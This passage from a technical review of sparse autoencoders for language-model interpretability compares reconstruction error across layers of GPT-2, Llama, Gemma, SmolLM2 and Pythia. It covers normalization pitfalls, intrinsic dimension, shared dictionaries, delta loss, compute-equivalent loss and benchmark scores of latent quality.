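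Division also removes a problem with the published measure, which compares the error with the squared length of the activation and not with its variance. Both widths at one layer share the same baseline, so it cancels out of their ratio. It does not cancel between layers. If the mean activation accounts for a share m of the mean squared length, then

normalized error = (1 − explained variance) / (1 − m)

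If two layers both have a published explained variance of 0.80, but m is 5% at one and 30% at the other, the normalized error would be 0.21 at the first and 0.29 at the second. Anyone reading a layer profile off the plots therefore needs to know how m changes with depth.

Llama Scope excludes the start-of-text token, which in this model accounts for nearly all of the dominant direction's variance. That distortion should therefore affect a profile from these autoencoders less than one for a model like SmolLM2, at least if the exclusion works equally well at every depth.

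The wider dictionary did contain some new features. Starting from a layer 15 latent that responds to historical events harmful to humanity, He and colleagues looked for similar latents in both dictionaries. The wide dictionary had one that responded only to Brexit, whereas the closest latent in the narrow one covered historical movements in general. This is one case at one layer, so it can't show whether late layers have more such features that a larger dictionary would capture.

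When He and colleagues applied their residual-stream autoencoders to the instruction-tuned version of Llama, only those at the last layer, just before the final normalization, did clearly worse. They did not explore why. Error also changes abruptly near the end of GPT-2 small, so it seems wise to report the last layer separately instead of averaging it with the rest.

### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Lieberum and colleagues plotted fidelity against L0 for roughly evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout both models and do not single out the middle layers. That description could fit a gradual rise, a gradual fall or a shallow peak, but it would be surprising if the middle layers were much harder to reconstruct than the rest.

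Comparing reconstruction error across layers at the same L0 would require interpolation. The team normalized the activations so that the same sparsity coefficients would work at different layers, but a given coefficient may not produce the same L0 at every layer.

Neuronpedia's page on one of these autoencoders, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists statistics that allow a rough estimate of its error. At an L0 of 80, the reconstruction is on average 0.92 times as long as the activation. Its relative reconstruction bias is 1.00, which normally means that rescaling every reconstruction by the same factor would not reduce the error. If so, the mean squared error is the activation's mean squared length minus the reconstruction's, which is about 1 − 0.92², or 15%, of the activation's mean squared length. The normalized error would be higher, because it divides by the variance, which is smaller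 than the mean squared length.

Layer 12 is the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and repeating the calculation at other layers would give a rough profile of reconstruction error by depth. This profile would have the same weakness as one based on Llama Scope, because the mean's share of the squared length may also change with depth.

Gemma Scope can be used to compare how much extra width helps at different depths, because it has autoencoders with 16,384 and 1 million latents at three layers of the 2B and 9B models, about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through. If error falls with the exponent of OpenAI's GPT-4 fit at k = 32, this 64-fold increase in width roughly halves the reducible part of the error. If the reducible part fell by clearly more or less than half at any of the three depths, the exponent there would be different.

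The million-latent autoencoders may not have trained long enough to converge, especially at the early layers if Gemma resembles GPT-2 small in this respect. The narrow ones probably did converge, since they trained on 4 billion tokens and needed at most 2.3 billion by the earlier estimate. If the million-latent ones did not, the measured gain from extra width would be too small at the early layer tested, a quarter of the way through the model.

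Three depths are also too few to find a late peak. Bloom's errors for GPT-2 small at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth are 0.030, 0.061 and 0.080. These values alone suggest a steady rise, but the error peaks at 83% of the depth and then falls. If the Gemma models have the same profile, the million-latent autoencoders would also show only a steady rise.

Gemma Scope 2 is better suited to finding a late peak in reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, and the deepest layer for which they trained the full range of widths is close to the relative depth where error peaks in GPT-2 small. Running the public autoencoders could provide the missing layer-by-layer error measurements and show whether the peak moves as models grow.

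### The profiles compared

| Subject model | Width | L0 | Easiest layer | Hardest layer | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, TopK | 32,768 (presumably) | 32 (presumably) | early layers | 10th or 11th of 12 | 83% or 92% |
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | 24,576 | 12–71 | embeddings | 10th of 12 | 83% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 18,432 | about 46 | 12th of 30 | 30th of 30 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 and 131,072 | 50 | in plots only | in plots only | in plots only |
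| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 16,384 to 1 million | varies | in plots only | in plots only | in plots only |
| Gemma 3, five sizes | 16,000 to 1 million | 10–150 | no comparison by depth | no comparison by depth | no comparison by depth |

The two rows for GPT-2 small come from different teams and different types of autoencoder, so the late peak in reconstruction error is fairly well established for that model. It is much less certain that the peak is typical, because GPT-2 small is an old model with only 12 layers. Each of its layers covers as much relative depth as two and a half layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

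### From a layer's error to its latent requirement

If two layers have dictionaries of the same width, the one with the higher error needs more latents to match the other's error, as long as extra latents reduce its error at all. The errors at a single width aren't enough to determine how many more it needs, and at a different target error, the other layer can be the one that needs more latents.

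Two widths per layer are enough to see this. If the errors are L₁ at width n₁ and L₂ at width n₂, and the floor is zero, then

b = ln(L₁ / L₂) / ln(n₂ / n₁)

and the latent requirement for a target T is

n = n₁ · (L₁ / T)^(1/b)

Here are two invented layers, P and Q, with the widths that Llama Scope uses:

| | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Error with 32,768 latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Error with 131,072 latents | 0.20 | 0.22 |
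| Exponent b | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Latents required for an error of 0.24 | 70,000 | 51,000 |
| Latents required for an error of 0.22 | 95,000 | 131,000 |

With the smaller dictionary, P has a higher reconstruction error than Q, and it needs more latents to reach an error of 0.24. But widening the dictionary reduces Q's error so little that Q needs more latents than P to reach 0.22.

Q's estimate is also less certain because its curve is flatter, so a small measurement error changes the estimate more. If both of Q's measured errors were 2% too high or too low, it could need anywhere from 41,000 to 63,000 latents to reach an error of 0.24. The same 2% would give a range of 66,000 to 75,000 for P.

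An error floor has little effect on the estimated number of latents when the target error lies between the two measured errors. If P had a floor of 0.10, the estimate for a target of 0.24 would fall only from 70,000 to 67,000 latents. For a target of 0.15, which is outside the measured range, the same floor would raise the estimate from about 350,000 to 524,000. Measurements at only two widths aren't enough to determine which estimate is right.

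Real layers may well cross in this way. Engels and colleagues found thatextra width in Gemma 2 reduced the nonlinear error only in layers away from the middle, which is weak evidence for such a crossing. If the total error follows the same pattern, the middle layers could need the largest autoencoders to reach a low error, even if their error is unremarkable at a modest width.

Llama Scope and Gemma Scope both have the data for a two-width estimate at every layer. For GPT-2 small, Bloom reports errors for one width at each layer, and OpenAI's series of widths at layer 8 gives an exponent of about 0.26. Together, these allow a rough estimate of how many latents layer 10 would need to match the error of 0.061 that 24,576 latents reach at layer 6. The estimate depends on assumptions about layer 10's exponent and error floor, which nobody has published.

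| Assumption about layer 10 | Increase in latents | Latents required |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.35, no floor | 2.9× | 72,000 |
| b = 0.26, no floor | 4.2× | 104,000 |
| b = 0.15, no floor | 12× | 300,000 |
| b = 0.26, floor of 0.02 | 7.3× | 180,000 |
| b = 0.26, floor of 0.04 | 26× | 630,000 |

Some of the known problems raise the estimate and others lower it. Layer 10 had slightly more active latents than layer 6, so the true gap is a little larger than the measured one. Shrinkage probably inflates the error more at layer 10, which would make the measured gap too large. OpenAI's exponent comes from TopK autoencoders, and error falls more slowly with width for the ReLU type that Bloom used, so the rows with a lower exponent may be more accurate. If layer 10's error had a floor above 0.061, no number of latents would bring it down to that level.

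In GPT-2 small, a layer near the end almost certainly needs more latents than one in the middle to reach this error. It probably needs several times as many, but that ratio is much less certain than the order. Training autoencoders of three or four widths at each of layers 3, 6 and 10, with k fixed and every run continued to convergence, would replace most of these assumptions with measurements and take little compute on a model this small.

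## Why some layers are harder to reconstruct

In GPT-2 small, early layers need the fewest latents and a layer near the end needs the most. The usual explanation is that the residual stream starts as little more than the current token, gathers context from layer to layer, and turns into a prediction of the next token near the output. Decent evidence supports this sequence, but the sequence matches the measured reconstruction errors only loosely. Depending on how researchers normalize the error, a single dominant direction in the activations can also make some layers look easier to reconstruct than others when all are equally hard.

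### Token, context, prediction

Before GPT-2's first layer, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. The model has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so a dictionary of 51,281 latents could in principle represent every possible sum with two active latents, one for the token and one for the position. A smaller dictionary does nearly as well because common tokens make up most text. Bloom's autoencoder for this point in the network had about 19,700 live latents, less than half the vocabulary size, and left 0.9% of the variance unexplained.

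Once attention has brought in earlier tokens, the same word has different vectors in different texts, so vocabulary size no longer limits the number of distinct vectors. But the residual stream still carries the token itself. Gao and colleagues found that about a quarter of their latents lie mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, presumably at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each of these latents responds to fewer than 100 different tokens, in a count that gives less weight to tokens that activate it weakly, while some of the other latents respond to as many as 1,000.

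Encoding position also uses some of the active latents. At layer 8, the same few latents were active most often in every autoencoder that Gao and colleagues examined. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger later in the context, another (35%) is stronger earlier, and a third (30%) marks the first position. A fourth (20%) responds to repetitive text such as lists of dates. Together, these four account for an average of 1.25 active latents per token, or 4% of the total at k = 32.

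At the output, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If most of that vector's variance reflects which tokens are likely to come next, a dictionary of roughly vocabulary size might again account for much of it. That would explain why the error drops at the end of GPT-2 small, but not why SmolLM2's error is highest in the last layer.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that the content changes in this order. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers to read different kinds of information from each layer of five language models, each with 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy at identifying which of 1,000 words appeared in a sentence fell sharply after the first few layers and partly recovered in later ones. Cheng and colleagues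 suggest that it recovers because the model needs concrete words again to produce its output. Accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning, such as spotting two swapped words or a noun that doesn't belong, peaked in the middle layers and mostly stayed at that level afterward.

This supports the order of events but doesn't show how large the effect on reconstruction is. A classifier can detect a feature that accounts for very little of the variance, and an autoencoder can miss the same feature with almost no increase in error.

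### Intrinsic dimension

Researchers can also measure how the residual stream's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate an activation among its neighbours, changes across layers. For example, points on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of two, even in a 768-dimensional space. If the layers that are harder to reconstruct had a higher intrinsic dimension, researchers could find them without training an autoencoder.

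The TwoNN estimator needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the points are spread evenly over such short distances, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows

P(μ ≤ x) = 1 − x^(−d)

where d here is the intrinsic dimension, not the residual dimension. Half of all ratios fall below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.02 in thirty. Neighbours crowd together at similar distances as the dimension grows, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The estimator finds the d that best fits the observed ratios.

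Noise inflates the estimate of intrinsic dimension at very short distances because it spreads points in every direction. The GRIDE estimator reduces this problem by comparing the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th. Researchers try several distances and choose a range over which the estimate stays roughly constant.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied TwoNN mainly to transformers for proteins and images. In the protein models, the intrinsic dimension peaked at 20–32 in the first third of the network, fell to 5–7, and rose again near the output. The image models also had an early peak, and the two larger ones had a second, shallower peak near the end.

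Valeriani and colleagues' results on text were preliminary. In GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, intrinsic dimension did not have a second peak as it did in the image models. In Llama 2 70B it had three peaks, with the first low point about 30% of the way through the layers. They also averaged the vectors over all positions in a sequence, which, in a check on an image classifier, lowered the intrinsic dimension without changing the general shape of its profile.

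Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension at the last token of 20-token passages from three collections of text. The estimates were on the order of ten at every layer, in residual streams of 4,096 dimensions. The first peak ran from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the five models (20% to 63% of the way through), and from 53% to 72% of the way through in the fifth, OPT-6.7B. All five had a second peak near the end, which was lower than the first except in OLMo-7B.

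The main peak comes too early to explain the error in GPT-2 small, which is highest 83% or 92% of the way through. The second peak is closer to that position, but Cheng and colleagues did not analyse it. The comparison is also between different models. Llama 3.1 8B would be a better test, since Llama Scope has autoencoders for all its layers and the Llama model in this study is its immediate predecessor.

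Results from models with random weights are another reason to doubt that intrinsic dimension determines the error. Cheng and colleagues found no peak in intrinsic dimension in Pythia before training, but Heap and colleagues found that the activations of untrained Pythia models were often about as hard to reconstruct as those of trained ones.

Intrinsic dimension and dictionary width measure different things, so a mismatch is not surprising. For example, two layers might each have ten features present on every token, at variable strengths, with the first layer drawing them from a pool of 1,000 features and the second from a pool of a million. Around any one activation, both layers vary in ten directions, so with enough data both have an intrinsic dimension of ten. But the second needs a dictionary up to a thousand times as wide. Intrinsic dimension is closer to the number of features present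 at once, and so to k, than to the dictionary width n.

The peak was higher in Pythia 6.9B than in Pythia 2.8B, and slightly higher again in Pythia 12B. If more features vary at once in larger models, a constant k would limit them more tightly. However, the peak grew proportionally less than the residual dimension d, so scaling k with d might overcompensate.

The position of the peak also matters when comparing models at equal relative depth. Cheng and colleagues found that models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and prediction loss). That figure comes from 15 combinations of model and text collection, but these include only five models, so it is less reliable than the number of combinations suggests. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that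 the first phase of processing also takes up fewer layers as training continues within a single run. A layer halfway through a strong model may therefore be at a later stage of processing than one halfway through a weak model.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses a third estimator, which gives a separate estimate around each point based on the distances to its k nearest neighbours. The paper applies it to what each MLP block adds to the residual stream, not to the stream itself, so the resulting profile should be compared with the reconstruction error on block outputs. In GPT-2 small, that error peaks around layer 6.

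### Later tokens are harder too

If context makes the residual stream harder to reconstruct, error should rise with token position as well as with layer depth. It does in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2.

The first position is very easy to reconstruct, partly because so few different vectors can occur there. Nothing comes before it, so its vector depends only on the first token, and a given layer of GPT-2 small can produce at most 50,257 different vectors. By the second position, there are more than two billion possible pairs of tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that error rises after the first position because the stream carries more features at later positions.

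Every position in a fixed-length context supplies the same number of activations, so unequal amounts of training data can't explain the rise. The number of active latents, k, was also the same at every position, so if later positions do carry more features, the autoencoder had to represent them with the same number of latents.

Lieberum and colleagues measured how reconstruction error changes with token position for each part of a layer halfway through Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with 131,072 latents. The error on attention outputs rose at first but was almost flat after 100 tokens. On MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. In the residual stream it kept rising for longer. They suggest that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLP blocks do more local work, such as recognizing short phrases. The error rose even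 though JumpReLU autoencoders can use more latents on harder tokens.

The parallel supports the idea that added context makes reconstruction harder, but it doesn't show that context causes the rise with depth. Plotting error against position at every layer would test this more directly. The curve should be nearly flat for ordinary tokens before the first layer, where no context has been added yet, and should steepen over the following layers. Lieberum and colleagues report qualitatively similar curves at other layers but don't compare their steepness.

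### Profiles that come from the measurement

The very long vectors at the first position help attention heads identify it as a place to put surplus attention. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can read, so it must still assign all of it when no token is relevant. Earlier work that Gao and colleagues cite describes heads putting this surplus on the first position.

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small may remove this large component at the last layer, where the model shifts to predicting the next token from the current position. The component is also absent from the earliest layers. A similar component in another model could therefore make the middle layers look easier to reconstruct than those at either end, which may be happening in SmolLM2.

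Suppose three layers each have ordinary content with a variance of 100, spread over many directions, and the autoencoder misses 20 of that variance. Each layer also has one more direction, which the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, but the variance of this direction differs between the layers.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of ordinary content | 100 | 100 | 100 |
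| Variance of the added direction | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Error | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Normalized error | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The autoencoder fails to reconstruct a fifth of the ordinary content at every layer, yet normalized error makes the middle layer look ten times as easy to reconstruct as the early one. With an exponent of 0.25 and no floor, reducing the early layer's normalized error to the middle layer's 0.02 would take 10,000 times as many latents.

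Even without a few extreme tokens, activations can be anisotropic, meaning that some directions dominate. They may all share a large offset, so that any two point roughly the same way, or they may vary much more along one direction than along the rest. Whether this affects the normalized error depends on the baseline and on how researchers scale the vectors.

In the example's middle layer, the added direction contributes 900 to the mean squared length. The next table shows three ways that can happen. In each case the autoencoder still misses a fifth of the ordinary content, so an undistorted measure would be 0.20.

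| Value along the added direction | One scaling constant, mean baseline | One scaling constant, zero baseline | Every vector scaled to length 1, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| +30 on half the tokens, −30 on the other half | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +30 on every token | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Scaling every vector to length 1 corrects for a few extreme tokens, as in the first row, and subtracting the mean corrects for a shared offset, as in the third. Neither helps when a direction varies strongly on all tokens. The only remedy then is to remove that direction before computing the error, as Delisle and Tan did.

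These columns match the main published measurements. Gao and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and used a mean baseline, so only the second kind of direction could distort their profile of GPT-2 small. Such a direction would create a false rise with depth only if it were strong in the early layers and weaker in later ones. I think the rise in GPT-2 small is therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact.

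The Gemma Scope figures use one constant and a mean baseline, and the first two kinds could affect them, although leaving out special tokens should help with the first. Llama Scope uses a zero baseline, and all three kinds could affect it, although it also leaves out the start-of-text token.

### One autoencoder for several layers

Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity in *Group-SAE* to save compute, training one autoencoder for each group of similar layers. Their results also help show whether every layer needs its own dictionary.

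They measured the distance between two layers as the angle between a token's residual vectors at those layers, divided by 180 degrees, so 0 means the same direction and 0.5 means perpendicular. Starting with every layer in its own group, they repeatedly merged the two closest groups, taking the distance between groups as the distance between their two most different layers. They then chose the smallest number of groups for which the largest distance within each group, averaged over the groups, stayed below 0.2, or 36 degrees. Reconstruction error rose more quickly above that threshold.

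The first and last of the grouped layers have little in common. When all of a model's layers except the final one were in one group, the largest angular distance between layers was 0.45 to 0.48, which is close to perpendicular. The final layer was excluded because it had a distinct error pattern and needed its own autoencoder.

All the autoencoders used TopK with k = 128. The full-width ones had an expansion factor of 16 and were trained on 1 billion tokens. For those trained on a group of layers, each activation came from a random layer in the group. Ghilardi and colleagues also trained a smaller autoencoder for every layer, choosing the widths so that the total compute matched that of the groups. The first row of errors is an estimate based on their statement that grouping raised the error by about 0.015 in all three models.

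| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers grouped | 11 | 23 | 15 |
| Groups | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Error, full width for every layer | about 0.093 | about 0.123 | about 0.167 |
| Error, full width for every group | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| Error, smaller width for every layer | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Compute saved by grouping | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

Grouping layers to share a dictionary raised the error by 9% to 16% and saved around half the compute. For the same compute, a wide dictionary shared between layers gave an error only 3% to 6% lower than a narrow dictionary for each layer. This advantage depended on the choice of groups, since evenly sized groups did about as badly as the narrow dictionaries.

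The absolute errors that Ghilardi and colleagues report may not be comparable with those in other papers, because they define their error measure as a ratio of squared distances in one place and of unsquared distances in another. If they used the second definition, the normalized errors are the squares of these figures, and the relative increase in error from grouping is roughly double.

The first and third rows of errors in the same table differ only in dictionary width, so they give a rough estimate of each model's scaling exponent. Assuming no error floor, the exponents are about 0.35 for Pythia 160M, 0.18 for 410M and 0.13 for 1B. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that error falls more slowly with width in larger models, but the support is weak because the full-width errors are approximate and 1 billion tokens is probably too few for the wider dictionaries to converge. The 1B model had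 the widest dictionaries of the three, so undertraining could produce the same trend.

The angle is also an imperfect guide to which layers can share a dictionary, because a shared offset makes it smaller. In the third case of the earlier table, suppose two layers have the same offset of 30, but their ordinary content, of length 10, points in perpendicular directions. The cosine between their vectors is 900/1,000, or an angular distance of 0.14. The layers would fall below the 0.2 threshold for sharing a dictionary despite having no ordinary content in common. Subtracting each layer's mean before measuring the angle would avoid this.

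Grouping neighbouring layers nonetheless did little harm, which shows that they can share many latents in these models. Within a group, a typical latent was most active at one layer but also active at the layers around it, and this spread was wider in the larger models. Adding up the latents each layer needs separately therefore overstates how many different latents a whole model needs.

Ghilardi and colleagues gave every group in a model the same width, so they did not test whether harder layers should get wider dictionaries. The answer depends on the goal. If the aim is the lowest average error for a fixed total number of latents, and every layer has the same exponent b and no floor, the best width for a layer is proportional to

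A^(1/(1+b))

where A is the size of its error curve, as before. In Bloom's measurements of GPT-2 small, the error at layer 10 was 46% higher than at layer 6. With b = 0.26, layer 10 should then get only 35% more latents than layer 6, and the average error of the two layers would fall by less than half a percent compared with equal widths.

Layer 10 needs about four times as many latents as layer 6 to reach the same error. Splitting a fixed total of latents this way raises the average error by about 5% compared with equal widths, so equal widths are a sensible default for a general-purpose collection. Much wider dictionaries at the hard layers are worthwhile mainly when researchers need to compare layers at equal accuracy.

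## When reconstruction error and model performance disagree

So far, the latent requirement has been the number of latents needed to reach a target normalized error. Researchers who want to preserve the subject model's abilities would set a target for delta loss instead, and those who want each latent to match one concept would need other measures. Changing the measure can change which layer needs the most latents, and a wider dictionary scores worse on some measures of latent quality.

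### Delta loss by layer

Gao and colleagues measured delta loss at each layer of GPT-2 small. Delta loss is the rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. It increased with every layer, including the last two, where normalized error fell. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones, followed the same pattern.

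The early layers are the easiest by both measures. The final layer is easier than the one or two before it by normalized error, but it is the hardest of all layers by delta loss. A researcher allocating latents by normalized error would therefore give the final layer fewer latents than the layers just before it, even though errors there increase the model's loss the most. Gao and colleagues found no clear relation between the two measures from layer to layer, so measuring one across layers doesn't replace measuring the other.

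Lieberum and colleagues' plots for Gemma Scope show delta loss varying smoothly with depth, but they don't give numbers for individual layers. It is therefore unclear whether delta loss keeps rising through the last layer in Gemma 2, as it does in GPT-2 small.

They report roughly similar normalized errors for autoencoders trained on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. Their explanation is that the stream is the only route from earlier layers to later ones, while a single block adds only a small part of it. Suppose an MLP block's output has 5% of the variance of the stream it joins. If an autoencoder misses a fifth of the output's variance, the error is 1% of the stream's variance. Missing a fifth of the stream's own variance produces an error twenty times as large. A residual-stream autoencoder may therefore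 need many more latents than an MLP autoencoder to keep delta loss equally low.

### Why the same error does different damage

Normalized error counts a mistake in every direction equally, but the rest of the model does not respond equally to every direction. For small errors, the KL divergence is approximately

½ (s₁e₁² + s₂e₂² + …)

where eᵢ is the error along direction i and sᵢ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in that direction. With two directions and sensitivities of 0.001 and 0.1, an error of 3 along the first and 1 along the second gives a divergence of about 0.05. Swapping the two errors leaves the squared error at 10 but raises the divergence to 0.45.

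Autoencoder errors seem to fall in unusually harmful directions. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), the LessWrong user wesg compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstruction raised the loss and the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. Shrunken latent values were not the cause. Because the ratio varies, measuring each layer's tolerance for random noise would not be enough to make errors at different layers comparable.

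The sensitivities also change with depth. An early error passes through many layers, each of which can amplify it by computing from a corrupted input. But those layers also add to the stream, which makes the original error a smaller part of the total. If the stream's squared length grows tenfold between an early layer and the output, an error that starts at 10% of the squared length and travels unchanged ends up at 1%. An error at the last layer isn't diluted before the model turns the vector into token scores. If it shifts the difference between the scores of the two most likely tokens by 0.5, their relative odds change by a factor of about 1.6.

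Dilution would explain why delta loss keeps rising in the last layers of GPT-2 small, although nobody has measured how much of the rise it accounts for.

The two measures can diverge widely within one layer, as they do at the first position, where vectors are very long. Gao and colleagues found significantly worse loss there than at other positions, even though the first position is the easiest to reconstruct. If a vector is ten times as long as usual, the content that predicts the next token may hold only 1% of its squared length, so an autoencoder could lose all of that content and still have a reconstruction error of 1%.

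### 98.2% of the loss, 10% of the compute

A raw delta loss is hard to interpret, so many papers report the fraction of loss recovered:

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and Gao and colleagues' autoencoder with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4.

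The preferred measure in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" is the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the original model has when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction. When the reconstruction replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The two figures measure the same rise in loss on different scales. Zeroing the residual stream cuts the later layers off from nearly everything the model has computed about the text, so the loss is far higher than that of even a poor language model. Most of the loss-recovered scale therefore covers models too bad to be useful, and the differences between useful models fall within its last few percent.

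An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, zero ablation raises it to 12, and loss depends on compute as

L(C) = 1.3 + 0.7·C^(−0.1)

where C is compute as a fraction of what the model received. OpenAI did not publish the actual losses, and these numbers are set so that its two figures coincide.

| Loss recovered | Added loss | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
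| 90% | 1.00 | 0.014% |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 98.2% | 0.18 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 87% |

Raising the score from 90% to 98.2% multiplies the equivalent compute by about 700. At 99%, the model would still perform like one trained with about a quarter of the compute.

The compute-equivalent measure has limits. It requires knowing how loss falls with compute for models of the same kind, which outsiders can't know for GPT-4. OpenAI used 64-token contexts throughout, so the 10% figure probably doesn't capture any damage to the model's use of longer texts. Because the damage can be uneven, a model may match a weaker model's average loss but lack some of the weaker model's abilities. On Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found the lowest delta loss on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and the highest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many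 languages. They suspect the autoencoders did badly on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text.

Delta loss can also mislead on text the model did not learn to predict. Lieberum and colleagues inserted autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into its chat version. On users' prompts, the reconstruction sometimes lowered the loss. They point out that chat training teaches a model to write good replies, not to predict what users type.

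### Small and large models at equal error

OpenAI compared subject models at equal normalized error. Drawing any conclusion about lost capability from equal errors requires two further conversions, both of which can depend on model size.

The first disagreement is between normalized error and delta loss. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one person's research log, describes middle-layer autoencoders at fixed sparsity. In larger models, their explained variance was better, but the loss after inserting the reconstruction was worse. The proposed cause is the way activation variance changes with model size. The log is explicitly not a scaling-law fit, and a single log is thin evidence, but the mechanism resembles the dominant directions that Delisle and Tan measured.

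The second conversion is from delta loss to equivalent compute. In the invented example, a model trained with a millionth of the large model's compute, a gap roughly equal to the range of OpenAI's series, would have a loss of 4.09. Adding 0.18 to that loss would make it equivalent to a model trained with 53% of its compute, whereas the same added loss makes the large model equivalent to one trained with 10% of its compute. Large models have already made the easy gains, so each further reduction in loss requires a bigger multiple of compute, and the same added loss undoes more of their training.

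The loss-recovered score would rank the two models in the opposite order. If zero ablation gave a loss of 12 in both, the small model would score 97.7% and the large one 98.2%.

If equal reconstruction errors add equal loss, OpenAI's comparison understates how many more latents a large model needs to preserve the same share of its training compute. Gao and colleagues report the compute equivalent only for GPT-4, so nobody has checked this. An open model family such as Pythia would suit a test, because its models share their training data and already give a rough curve of loss against compute.

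### Which scores improve with width

People usually train these autoencoders to get useful latents, and reconstruction is a means to that end. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests for latent quality and applied them to Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,384 to 1 million latents, on the three layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B that have the widest dictionaries.

| Score | What it tests | Effect of more width |
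|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | model's predictions with the reconstruction inserted | improves |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where it activates | improves |
| Feature absorption | whether a concept's main latent is missing on some examples | worsens |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether zeroing a few latents removes one unwanted concept from a classifier | worsens |
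| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether zeroing one concept's latents leaves other concepts alone | worsens |
| Sparse probing | whether one latent identifies a labelled concept | no trend reported |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes biology knowledge and little else | no trend reported |

These trends held for both models. Karvonen and colleagues plotted the scores but did not tabulate them, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its magnitude.

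The best layer depended on the task, with sparse probing scoring higher at later layers and unlearning working best at earlier ones. Three quarters of the way through both models, unlearning scores were close to zero at every dictionary width, so a larger dictionary did not make up for the choice of layer.

Feature absorption is one of the scores that worsen, and the pressure to reconstruct well with few active latents can cause it directly. Suppose an autoencoder has a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". But if the "snake" latent's direction also includes the starting letter, the general latent can stay off, which frees one of the k active latents to reduce the error elsewhere. The general latent then activates on most S words but not on a few exceptions that are hard to predict.

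In *SAEBench*, a classifier trained on the residual stream finds the direction that represents each first letter. The score for a word is the absorbing latents' contribution along that direction divided by the combined contribution of the absorbing and main latents. If the main latents contribute 2 and the absorbing latents 3, the score is 0.6.

A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, which creates more opportunities for absorption. Absorption may account for part of the fall in reconstruction error with width at constant k, although nobody has measured how much. *A is for Absorption*, the 2024 paper that named the problem, tested hundreds of autoencoders and suggests that changing the width or sparsity is not enough to remove it.

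Karvonen and colleagues saw similar trends in autoencoders of their own with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They gave every width the same 500 million training tokens, so the widest may have been undertrained. That probably doesn't explain the absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), going from 5 million to 500 million training tokens on Gemma 2 2B raised the absorption score from 0.10 to 0.21, while loss recovered barely moved, from 0.995 to 0.997. Undertrained dictionaries should then show less absorption, not more. (Those autoencoders had well over a thousand active latents per token, far more than usual, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

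The evidence from SCR and TPP is much weaker. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the *SAEBench* scores by repeating them with new random seeds, checking them on synthetic autoencoders with known answers, and testing whether they differed between stages of training. SCR and TPP failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them. The other scores were also noisier than researchers had assumed. Of the three declines with width, only the one in absorption still deserves some confidence.

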